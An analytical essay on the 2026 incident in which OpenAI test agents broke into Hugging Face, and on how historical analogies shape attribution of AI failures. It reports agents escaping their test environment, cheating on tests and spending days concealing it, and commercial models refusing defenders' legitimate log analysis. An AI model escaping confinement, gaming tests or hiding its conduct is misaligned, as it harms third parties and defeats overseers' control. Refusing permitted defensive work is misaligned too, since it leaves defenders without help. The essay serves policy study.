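Hugging Face knew a good deal about what had happened but not who had done it. It could not identify the AI model behind the agent, but said that someone might have either tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safety rules or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without such rules. Either way, an outsider would have been misusing AI to attack the company. Neither explanation was right, so the list was too short, as the public's list of explanations for the *Maine* had been in 1898. The disclosure also called the unknown party "the attacker", although nobody had yet established that a person wanted to break in.

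It was still a sensible first guess, since break-ins are usually deliberate. The staff had also found a useful clue: the agent seemed to run on software made for security research.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive, may have followed that clue. On 21 July, after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had admitted responsibility, Delangue (2026) wrote on X, "We suspected last week's cyberattack might have come from a frontier lab", meaning a company that develops the most advanced models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) then reported that he had said this at the time of the attack. He may well have suspected a frontier lab before OpenAI's admission, but the disclosure of 16 July doesn't mention it, and people who have just learned an answer often remember having expected it.

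The disclosure compared the breach with a forecast rather than a past event, saying that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting. As with the "cyber Pearl Harbor", people had a description ready before anything happened, and the description included an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, noted that the company had not attributed the breach, and mentioned foreign states and criminals only as groups that were starting to develop their own tools. A security executive quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* used the image of a burglar who never sleeps and tries a thousand doors at once, which conveys the speed of the intrusion but does not suggest who was behind it.

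China entered the discussion because Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the breach. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which refused because their safety rules could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that safety restrictions were putting American models at a competitive disadvantage. The article appeared on 21 July, when the intruder was still publicly unknown. *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026), from the Chinese state news service ECNS, quotes him as saying that "the guardrails actually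 impaired defensive security."

Sacks drew a lesson about the race with China from a security failure that nobody had yet explained. He was not blaming anyone too early, because the refusals would have hampered the defenders whoever the intruder was. But the explanation mattered for his lesson, because the models that did the damage turned out to have been running with some of their own restrictions switched off. Hugging Face had also written that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

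The closest thing to an accusation against China was a prediction about a hypothetical event. *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* (Afonin, 2026) describes a thread that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, posted on 17 July about a new Chinese open-weight model. Ball predicted that people would notice the danger of such models when an "infinitely self-replicating agent escaped from a Chinese lab." The wording recalls the suspicion that Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Ball wasn't writing about the Hugging Face breach, and Afonin finds no evidence that he knew who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agent behind the breach was its own.

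The developer identified itself before anyone could learn whether such expectations would have led to an accusation. Nobody had died, and no government had to choose a response in those five days. OpenAI says its security staff had noticed the activity themselves, but according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. Other victims may have waited longer to learn who was responsible. A Reuters report in Business Standard, *Ten days that changed course of AI* (2026), says that by September AI companies had acknowledged that their models had hacked into other companies' systems during tests, in most cases months earlier and without the developers' knowledge.

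### "Rogue" agents and accidents

OpenAI explained on 21 July that it had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

This settled who was responsible but made the question of intent harder, because when an AI agent does harm, investigators have to ask both what its operators intended and what goal the agent was pursuing. OpenAI had not meant to attack anyone, but the agents' goal took longer to establish. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI systems, to assess the agents independently (OpenAI, 2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter,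 told a Senate subcommittee in September that about 700 agents had taken part in the breach, and that it was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". Painter said the agents had developed ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, so the first account, of a single theft of exam answers, was incomplete.

Commentators had labelled the breach well before this. The programmer Simon Willison called it an accident the day after OpenAI's announcement, in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Barry (2026) also called it an accident, in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, and argued that expert assessments and tests had given good reason to expect that models could do this. Many news organisations wrote that the models had "gone rogue".

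Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She wrote on X on 22 July that both lead "to groupthink" because people cannot tell autonomy from a faulty reward function, the measure of success that a system is built to maximise. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported her view that the system was doing a task OpenAI had directed it to do, with access OpenAI had given it. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a similar point in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). He said that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and that talk of an agent acting on its own eased some of the pressure on the company.

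Khlaaf and Cools are right that the word "rogue" moves attention from the company to its product. A rogue employee has broken with his employer, and the employer can present itself as another victim. Khlaaf's remark about access is harder to accept, because OpenAI had confined the models to a restricted environment and nobody had told them to enter Hugging Face's systems. She could answer that the failure was still human, since OpenAI's engineers should have known how weak such confinement is.

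Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, emphasised how little direction the models had needed. He compared them to a student who is locked in a room, gets out and goes to the teacher's house to steal the answer key. The comparison makes a strange event easy to follow, but it also suggests that the software had a student's motives. Platformer, a technology newsletter, argues that both sides can be right, since AI companies can be responsible for models they do not fully control, and this seems the best reading of the evidence. Most of the dispute over the word "rogue" is about whether investigators should start with the model's behaviour or the company's decisions, and they can examine both.

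### A warning without a precedent

Theo Bearman, a former British official who studies AI policy, called the breach a "quintessential warning shot" and asked for regulation of the most powerful models. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate in September that such incidents "are our warning shots" and that people might not be so lucky next time. An OpenAI spokesman also called the breach a warning, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026).

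A person normally fires a warning shot to show what he will do next. Nobody intended the Hugging Face breach as a warning, so people who call it a warning shot are predicting a later disaster. In Khong's formula, the breach is A, the source case, and the predicted disaster is B. Hobbhahn connected the two by arguing that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than researchers are improving the tools to control them. His argument therefore rests on more than a resemblance, but one contained breach is weak evidence of how likely the disaster is.

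OpenAI and Delangue preferred the word "unprecedented". In a post of 25 July, reported in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue wrote that an unprecedented event "deserves an unprecedented response". He asked OpenAI to release the details of the breach and to provide computing power worth $100 million for building defences. Speakers who call an event unprecedented can't cite past cases to support their argument, but they also make it harder for anyone to ask how companies handled similar ones.

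SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that there were similar cases. It finds the operator's speed and autonomy new, but not its methods, and draws the lessons of an ordinary break-in, such as isolating systems that run other people's code and limiting what each credential can open. A company could act on these comparisons without deciding whether the breach was an attack, an accident or a rebellion.

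### The Senate and the Chinese lead

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation on 10 September into the Hugging Face breach and other cases of "AI models going rogue". On 30 September he chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The title covered two kinds of event. The Hugging Face breach had no human attacker behind it, but one witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, described a person who had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed to get in.

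Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that criminal laws have traditionally required proof of human intent, which may not exist when an agent causes the harm. He urged senators to consider strict liability for cases where agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Hawley summarized the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it." Under strict liability, a company pays for certain harms whether or not it was at fault, so a court could decide who pays without settling whether the agents were rogue.

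The senators' disagreement about China did not follow party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said that slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no halt in development. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted the "whole China hypothesis". He asked why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents run loose in its economy.

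Peters and Ernst reasoned as people do after a Sputnik moment, which is what Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's model in 2025. They treated a rival's progress as the main danger, though the event was an American company losing control of its own systems. Gallego reasoned from how the Chinese government has behaved, which Zelikow calls direct knowledge. This is better evidence than a general belief about rivals. Reuters reports that China has proposed duties for developers, security assessments and outside testing. Such evidence isn't conclusive, because a government that controls what its citizens read may still let its laboratories take risks.

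In Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, a report on the breach for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, experts say that the use of GLM-5.2 proves the value of openness and that blocking technology cannot reduce global risks. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* adds that Chinese state media increasingly describe the country's open models as a response to an American-led "AI Iron Curtain". In September, state media accused Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of "Cold War tactics" after he called for slower development. Chinese state media thus invoke the Cold War to complain about containment, whereas Americans who invoke it usually want their country to win a race.

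Shrenik Kothari, an American analyst who follows the industry for the investment bank Baird, agreed that safety restrictions were giving Chinese companies an opening, but thought American developers should give trusted defenders wider access and keep the restrictions for everyone else.

### Comparisons that were already in circulation

Most of the historical comparisons for an AI disaster were published before July 2026. *It's going to take a catastrophic event* (Cuthbertson, 2025) collects several of them. Futurism, a technology news site, repeats a remark Michael Wooldridge made to The Guardian. Just Security (2025) published an essay on how the United States could avoid an AI "Chernobyl moment".

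| Past event | Who drew the comparison, and when | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearl Harbor | Mario Herger, technology researcher, in a 2021 blog post | To argue that people will take AI safety seriously only after a disaster |
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | Just Security, 2025 | To argue for light oversight that prevents a public backlash and protects the American lead |
| Plane crashes and oil spills | Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, April 2025 | To argue for recording failures and learning from them |
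| The atomic bomb | A questioner at a New York lunch, December 2025 | To ask Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he felt like J. Robert Oppenheimer |
| The *Hindenburg* airship fire of 1937 | Michael Wooldridge, Oxford computer scientist, February 2026 | To warn that one disaster could end interest in a technology |

Herger's "AI Pearl Harbor" could be an attack or an accident. He wrote of an attack in which an AI kills thousands of people or steals hundreds of billions of euros, but he also imagined humanoid robots turning on people because of a glitch. He uses Pearl Harbor as an example of a shock that finally makes a country act, and Chernobyl would have served equally well. A listener who hears only the phrase may still think of the Japanese attack and start looking for an attacker. McGregor hopes that a public record of smaller failures will let society learn "without a need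 for learning from a Pearl Harbor moment."

The essay in Just Security uses an analogy to nuclear accidents to support an AI race with China. It draws its lesson from the aftermath, when nuclear power lost public support and countries built far fewer reactors, rather than from the failures and secrecy that are usually emphasized. It warns that an AI disaster could bring heavy regulation and let China "leapfrog" the United States. It also recommends precautions, including a central system for reporting AI incidents and more government expertise. But an official who accepted this reading of Chernobyl might worry more about the public's reaction to an incident than about its cause.

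Wooldridge makes a similar prediction from a weaker analogy. He said the *Hindenburg* disaster "destroyed global interest in airships", and that AI faces a real risk of the same. But aeroplanes were already overtaking airships by 1937, so people who gave up on airships could still fly. Companies and governments have no comparable substitute for AI, so a single accident is less likely to end interest in it.

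When someone compared him to Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb, Altman answered that AI would "transform the trajectory of human history" and that he felt the weight of responsibility. The comparison is as much a compliment to Altman as a warning about AI, because it presents him as the person who changed the world.

Cuthbertson opens with a false alarm, which bears more directly on ambiguous attacks. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty near Moscow, saw five incoming missiles on his screen. He distrusted the computer and didn't report an attack. He was right, because the system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Cuthbertson uses the story to show that computer errors can be dangerous. Officials can also cite it as a reason to doubt a machine's report of an attack, much as critics of hasty retaliation cite the Gulf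 of Tonkin, but both events are poor guides to whether the next alarm is false.

In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, Brianna Rosen argues that comparing AI to the printing press, the Industrial Revolution or the internet gives people a false sense of security, because AI differs from them in speed and scale. Rosen directs a programme on cyber policy at Oxford and once worked at the White House National Security Council. Past revolutions seem reassuring partly because we know that societies survived them. Her objection is strongest against people who conclude from them that AI will turn out well, but historians could still use them to study narrower questions, such as how long workers took to find new jobs.

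Rosen also told journalists that American forces had nearly boarded a ship in a confrontation with China before officials realised that an AI had invented the intelligence about its nuclear cargo. She was referring to recent news reports, and Cybernews does not confirm the story. If it is true, it resembles Tonkin more closely than any comparison in the table, because the false evidence came before any decision to board and nearly caused one.

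Only Petrov, who was judging an alarm as it happened, and the officials in Rosen's story were trying to explain an event whose cause was unknown. The others were forecasting, campaigning or answering a reporter. Their remarks are good evidence of which past events people will recall after the next incident, but not evidence that the comparisons have changed anyone's judgement.

### The nuclear comparison in research and strategy

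Scholars have developed the comparison with nuclear weapons much further than the others. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI, and reviewed 43. She sorted them by whether they deal with the first years of a new technology, international security, international institutions or domestic safety rules.

Some of these lessons are specific. Toby Ord, one of the writers she reviews, notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the American bomb. He concludes that an AI developer could not count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind, and so should not leave safety work until the end. Other researchers study the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.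 From this, a group led by Boudreaux infers that countries will not accept rules for AI that lock in a rival's advantage. In both cases the writers can explain why the outcome might recur.

Critics reply that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology, developed largely by private companies, and would be hard for inspectors to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry, and the differences can show that a policy designed for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. It also makes ambitious proposals seem legitimate, because governments once seriously discussed giving up their bombs.

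Her first two uses can improve someone's judgement, but the third is closer to persuasion. A precedent can get a bold plan onto the agenda without showing that the plan would work, and the Baruch Plan failed. Her sample also favours the comparison, because she excluded works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or did not make recommendations. It would therefore miss most researchers who considered the analogy and dropped it.

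*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the analogy to propose policy for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, and rejects comparisons with electricity and the printing press because they fail to emphasise the danger to national security. It proposes that governments track computer chips and keep them from terrorists, as they do with uranium.

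Hendrycks and colleagues model their main idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power does not strike first because it expects a devastating reply. Under MAIM, a state does not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it expects rivals to sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, since such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make the standoff more stable by announcing in advance how they would escalate, allowing some transparency into data centres and building them far from cities.

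The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the names suggest. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable strike, whereas a state following MAIM acts when it believes, from incomplete intelligence, that a rival's project is about to become dangerous. American analysts made the same kind of judgement about Soviet missiles after Sputnik and overestimated their number many times over. Preventive attack is a closer precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the example of the United States, which considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so.

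Ambiguous attacks would also occur in a world where people expected sabotage. If a large training project failed, its owners would have to decide whether the cause was a fault, an accident in someone else's laboratory or a rival's first attack. Greater transparency might help them, but a government with an announced plan of escalation would still have to work out who was responsible before following it. In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had a full log of the agent's actions but could not tell from it who had set the agent running.

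## What each comparison would imply about an unexplained AI failure

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI admitted responsibility within days. If an AI agent killed people while the United States was in a dispute with another power, officials would be under more pressure to explain the event and have less time to check any comparison they drew. The invented incident below is meant to show what four comparisons would lead officials to believe and do.

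### A hypothetical incident

Suppose Chinese coastguard ships are stopping cargo bound for Taiwan, and American warships are on their way. On a Monday morning, an AI agent disables software that hundreds of American hospitals use to schedule treatment and dispense drugs. It also disables a card payment processor's network. By evening, hospitals in eleven states are turning ambulances away and many shops take only cash. Nine patients die that week after delays in treatment.

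Engineers recover enough of the agent's logs to see that no person was directing each step. The agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model. China denies involvement, and no company or criminal group claims the agent. For ten days investigators cannot tell whether Chinese officers launched it, criminals lost control of it, or it escaped from a test at an American company.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put a similar problem to 50 people in four exercises for RAND, an American research organisation. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the others were policy analysts. Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first round, nobody told them who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, they learned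 that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

The table applies the six tasks of Khong's AE framework to the hypothetical incident. It shows what an official would conclude if he accepted the usual lesson of each past event.

| Task | Pearl Harbor | Sputnik | Chernobyl | Tonkin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Define the situation | China has struck first | China is ahead in AI, or soon will be | Somebody's own system has failed | The report of an attack may be wrong |
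| Assess the stakes | The country's safety and its ability to defend Taiwan | Leadership in AI | Patients' lives and trust in the technology | A war begun by mistake |
| Find a response | Retaliate and put forces on alert | Spend more and lift restrictions on American developers | Shut down similar systems and inspect them | Hold back and publish the evidence |
| Predict success | The country will unite and win | The country will catch up, as it did in space | Early disclosure will limit the harm | Better evidence will come with time |
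| Judge whether it is right | Self-defence justifies force | A democracy ought to lead | People at risk deserve a warning | The public deserves proof before a war |
| Identify dangers | Waiting invites a second blow | A pause helps China | Secrecy lets the failure spread | Officials may pick evidence that suits them |

People who name these events don't always mean the usual lesson. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, told *The Guardian* that a "Chernobyl" might come that year or the next. According to 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), he meant a worldwide blackout caused by an AI attack, or a hack that stopped global payments for a week. He likened that summer's agent incidents to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI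 Crisis by 2027* explains that he was comparing their scale. A minister who borrowed Hinton's "Chernobyl" after the hypothetical incident could therefore mean an enemy attack, while listeners thought of a faulty reactor.

### Presumed causes and first actions

The comparison with Pearl Harbor would lead people to suspect China of an attack, because of the dispute over Taiwan. The comparison with Chernobyl points to the agent's developer, the hospitals' software supplier or the regulator who approved the software. The comparison with Tonkin gives a reason to distrust the first cause that officials announce, but doesn't suggest another.

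The comparison with Sputnik is compatible with almost any cause, including an American company's own mistake. If China launched the agent, an official can say the attack proves how far Chinese AI has advanced. Tracing the agent to a laboratory in California would refute the comparison with Pearl Harbor, but not necessarily the one with Sputnik.

These differences matter because the responses conflict. The players in the RAND exercises said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States would have to act quickly to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. Smith and colleagues report that the players regarded these options as mutually exclusive.

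So an official who acts on the Pearl Harbor comparison on the second day may destroy the cooperation he would need if the agent had escaped from a laboratory. If he acts too soon on the Chernobyl comparison, for example by sending Beijing a list of the affected networks, he would be telling the attacker what worked if China had launched the agent.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But they said they would lean towards more aggressive responses if they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

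### Evidence sought and overlooked

An official who thinks of Pearl Harbor would ask the intelligence agencies for evidence of Chinese military orders, ship movements and intrusions into American supply networks. He would probably find some whether or not China had launched the agent, because China's forces are already moving and its hackers are probably already spying. He would have less reason to ask American AI companies whether any of their test agents had gone missing.

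An official who thinks of Chernobyl would first ask for the companies' test records. He would also ask about recent changes to the hospitals' software and about earlier failures that had done no harm, and he might not consult the intelligence agencies until later. An official who remembers Tonkin would ask for the original logs and any reports that the first summary had left out. He might demand more proof than anyone could gather in ten days, and so fail to act on a real attack. An official who thinks of Sputnik would ask how Chinese models compare with American ones, which would tell him very little about who disabled the hospitals.

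The agent's Chinese model is poor evidence of a Chinese attack, though it would attract attention. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a recent theft of customer data from South Korean financial organisations. A hacker from China allegedly used tools based on Chinese models to steal the data, then asked Claude Code, an American product, for help finding places to sell it. An attacker's tools and nationality, even when both are known, do not show that his government sent him.

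### What followed Three Mile Island

The accident comparison rests on two well-documented events whose aftermaths were more complicated than the lessons people draw from them. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

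President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported seven months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The commissioners accepted that the operators had made mistakes, but traced these to poor training, confusing control rooms and a regulator that paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people running it. They also found that a valve of the same kind had stuck open at a reactor in Ohio in 1977. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but no new instructions reached the plant.

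This is a good model for an inquiry into an AI failure. A commission that had stopped at operator error would have missed the warning from Ohio. If a hospital employee gave the agent a badly worded command, investigators would still have to ask why the agent could act on it in hundreds of hospitals.

*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes stricter federal inspections and training standards between 1979 and 1985. The industry also began to police itself. According to Brookings (2016), companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they recognised that another serious accident anywhere in the world could put them out of business. AI companies might have a similar motive after the hypothetical incident. But unlike nuclear utilities, which could see who else was running reactors, AI developers cannot see everyone who has downloaded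 an open-weight model.

The usual lesson is weakest on reactor orders. Just Security cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide. In the United States, much of the decline came before the accident. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, construction costs had more than doubled, and building a plant took twelve years, up from about seven in 1970. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* points out that a book subtitled *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved* had already come out in 1978.

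Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, calculate that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The Wilson Quarterly counted 40 cancelled orders in the four years before it and another 61 by the mid-1980s, or roughly ten a year in both periods. These figures do not show a sudden break, though the accident may have prevented a recovery.

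Public opinion did change sharply. In one poll taken just before the accident, 53 per cent supported building more nuclear plants and 29 per cent were opposed. Afterwards, a majority were opposed. An official who remembers only this change and the lack of new reactor orders may conclude that one accident destroyed the industry. He may then resist any public inquiry into an AI failure, for fear that it would destroy the AI industry too.

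### What followed Chernobyl

Chernobyl better supports the lesson that secrecy makes a failure worse. Soviet authorities waited about 36 hours to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant. Their first public statement, on the evening of 28 April 1986, was only a few sentences long and followed questions from Swedish diplomats. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

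Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident because radioactive dust with a recognisable composition crossed its border. An AI agent that spreads between countries also leaves traces, but the Hugging Face logs did not identify the developer of the agent they recorded. A foreign government that found the same agent in its own hospitals might know that it was affected too, but not who had developed the agent.

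In September 1986, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first obliges a country to notify others quickly of a nuclear accident that could send significant radiation across a border. The second sets out how countries request and provide help. Negotiators left countries free to decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. A similar agreement on AI would probably meet the same difficulty, since governments would most want to know about systems that include each other's military AI.

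The RAND players wanted to set up a back channel to China before a crisis, for discussing rogue agents, because they doubted they could set one up in time once a crisis began. In the hypothetical incident, American officials could use the channel to ask whether the agent was also in China's networks. They could not simply believe the answer, but they could ask for technical details, which would be easier to check than a denial.

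The Soviet government also misled people about the cause after it admitted the accident. In August 1986 its experts gave the IAEA an account that put most of the blame on the operators. Six years later an IAEA advisory group revised its view and gave much more weight to the reactor's design, partly because of facts that the Soviet account had omitted. So even after officials agree to call an AI failure an accident, they still depend on the developer to explain the cause, and the developer may prefer to blame the user.

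### How an accident comparison can mislead

A skilled attacker may want the victim to suspect an accident. In 2009 and 2010, centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant broke down in unusual numbers. Malicious software, later named Stuxnet and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. According to press accounts, Iranian staff suspected faulty parts and mistakes by colleagues. This was a sensible first guess, since equipment usually fails for such reasons, and it gave the attackers more time.

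China could exploit the same habit in the hypothetical incident by making an agent behave as though it had escaped from a test. After the events of 2026, American officials might then spend a week questioning their own laboratories.

Officials who correctly diagnose an accident can still respond too broadly. If they ordered every hospital to disconnect its AI systems, hospitals that had never used the faulty software would lose working tools, and some patients could die. The RAND players wanted to shut down the riskiest systems but did not know which those were, whether the government could shut them down or how much economic damage this would cause. Just Security similarly criticizes Germany, which closed all 17 of its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan and became more dependent on Russian fuel. But Germany had first passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so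 Fukushima, like Three Mile Island, is an imperfect example of an accident causing a retreat from the technology.

### How a comparison sets the starting estimate

An analogy can affect an official's conclusion by changing how likely he thinks an attack is before he examines any evidence. Suppose two officials hear about the hospitals on Monday. One thinks of ordinary software failures and puts the chance of a hostile attack at 20 per cent. The other thinks of Pearl Harbor and puts it at 70 per cent.

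On Wednesday, investigators discover that the agent first entered the hospitals' software three weeks earlier. The officials agree that this is twice as likely if somebody planned an attack as if the agent escaped by accident. Each should therefore double his odds of a planned attack. The first official began with odds of 1 to 4, which become 2 to 4, or 33 per cent. The second began with odds of 7 to 3, which become 14 to 3, or 82 per cent.

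| Starting estimate of an attack | After the clue | If he counts the clue twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 70% | 82% | 90% |

Both officials have reasoned correctly from the clue, but they still disagree about whether an attack is more likely than not. If the government's rule were to retaliate at an 80 per cent probability of attack, the second official would be ready to act, while the first would need much more evidence. Three independent clues of this strength would raise his estimate to only 67 per cent, below where the second official started.

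In the last column, an official hears about the clue from a security company, reads it again in an intelligence summary based on the company's report, and treats the two as independent evidence. His odds double a second time, although he has learned nothing new.

Officials can also count the dispute over Taiwan twice. It is reasonable to suspect China because of the dispute, and that may be why the second official thought of Pearl Harbor and chose 70 per cent. If so, he would be counting the dispute again if he told a meeting that the estimate should go up because China has a motive.

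An analogy can also change what a clue seems to mean. Japan was still negotiating with the United States while its carriers approached Hawaii, so an official who has Pearl Harbor in mind may take China's denial as a sign of guilt. An official who has Chernobyl in mind may interpret an American company's denial the same way. Guilty and innocent parties both issue denials, so neither official should change their estimate much.

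### When a base rate is legitimate

The first official's estimate of 20 per cent is not better merely because it is lower. Everyone needs a starting estimate, and history is a proper source for one if it supplies a base rate, meaning the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. To use a base rate honestly, an official has to say which cases he counted and why they resemble the present one. He should also choose the cases before he knows what rate they will produce.

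How an official interprets an unexplained AI failure depends heavily on which past cases they recall. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted hospitals in England, and the United States later blamed North Korea. The next month, the NotPetya malware, which American officials attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine and disabled computers at a hospital group in Pennsylvania. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines, with no attacker involved. An official who recalled only the 2017 cases would suspect a hostile state, while one who recalled only the 2024 case would suspect a mistake. NotPetya doesn't fit either expectation well, because it was a deliberate attack but there is little sign that the attackers were targeting Pennsylvania.

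Three famous cases are far too few to estimate a percentage from. A proper count would include the many smaller failures that hospitals repaired within a day. But it should exclude ordinary power cuts and failed disks, because investigators in the hypothetical incident already know that an AI agent was moving through the networks.

A base rate can also go out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He argues that AI will change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. If he is right, the rarity of crippling attacks before 2026 is weaker evidence of how rare they will be afterwards. But AI may make serious accidents more common too, so his argument would not show that any particular failure is an attack.

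An official is using an analogy in place of evidence if he can name only one past event and treats what happened then as a finding about the present case. He is also doing so if no discovery would lower his estimate. Proof that an American company had lost an agent that weekend should drastically reduce the 70 per cent estimate. If the second official answers that China must have stolen the agent, he needs evidence of a theft, because the comparison with Pearl Harbor doesn't show that one occurred.

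### Which comparison would probably prevail

Nobody has seen an AI incident like the hypothetical one, so any forecast of the reaction relies on inference from exercises, earlier cases and people's interests. Comparisons with Pearl Harbor would probably dominate the first few days in Washington, mainly because people would have died during a dispute with China.

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) provides the best evidence about foreign tension. It reports three wargames that Harding and her colleagues ran at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, with senior experts playing cabinet members. In the China game, Beijing quarantined Taiwan, and then somebody poisoned thousands of people through a water plant in Chicago. The intelligence agencies had low confidence that China was responsible. Some players urged caution, but the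 Taiwan crisis seemed to reduce the players' doubts about who the attacker was. The players mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago 11 times.

Brake, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, had warned of the same danger, that a country in a geopolitical crisis may attribute a cyberattack to the wrong party. American politicians have also had more practice responding to a Chinese attack than to the alternatives. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise, set during a crisis over Taiwan, in which members of two House committees faced an AI agent trained on more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. Someone who has rehearsed a Chinese attack will probably think of that explanation before considering a lost test agent.

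Deaths make people want a culprit and a response. In another of the CSIS games, Iran breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands, and the players immediately called for military strikes. The deaths may not fully explain that reaction, because the intelligence agencies were also highly confident that Iran was responsible, and Iran was the least powerful of the three opponents. Nine deaths from delayed treatment would be less visible than a broken dam. In the Russia game, where a blackout had led indirectly to a few deaths, the players disagreed about whether such deaths counted as an act of war.

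Harding also included a hostile state in each scenario, which biased the games towards a foreign culprit and gave the players little reason to consider an accident. She found that they did not ask about the attacker's intent, and when prompted, most said it did not matter. In a real AI failure, intent would be part of what they needed to discover.

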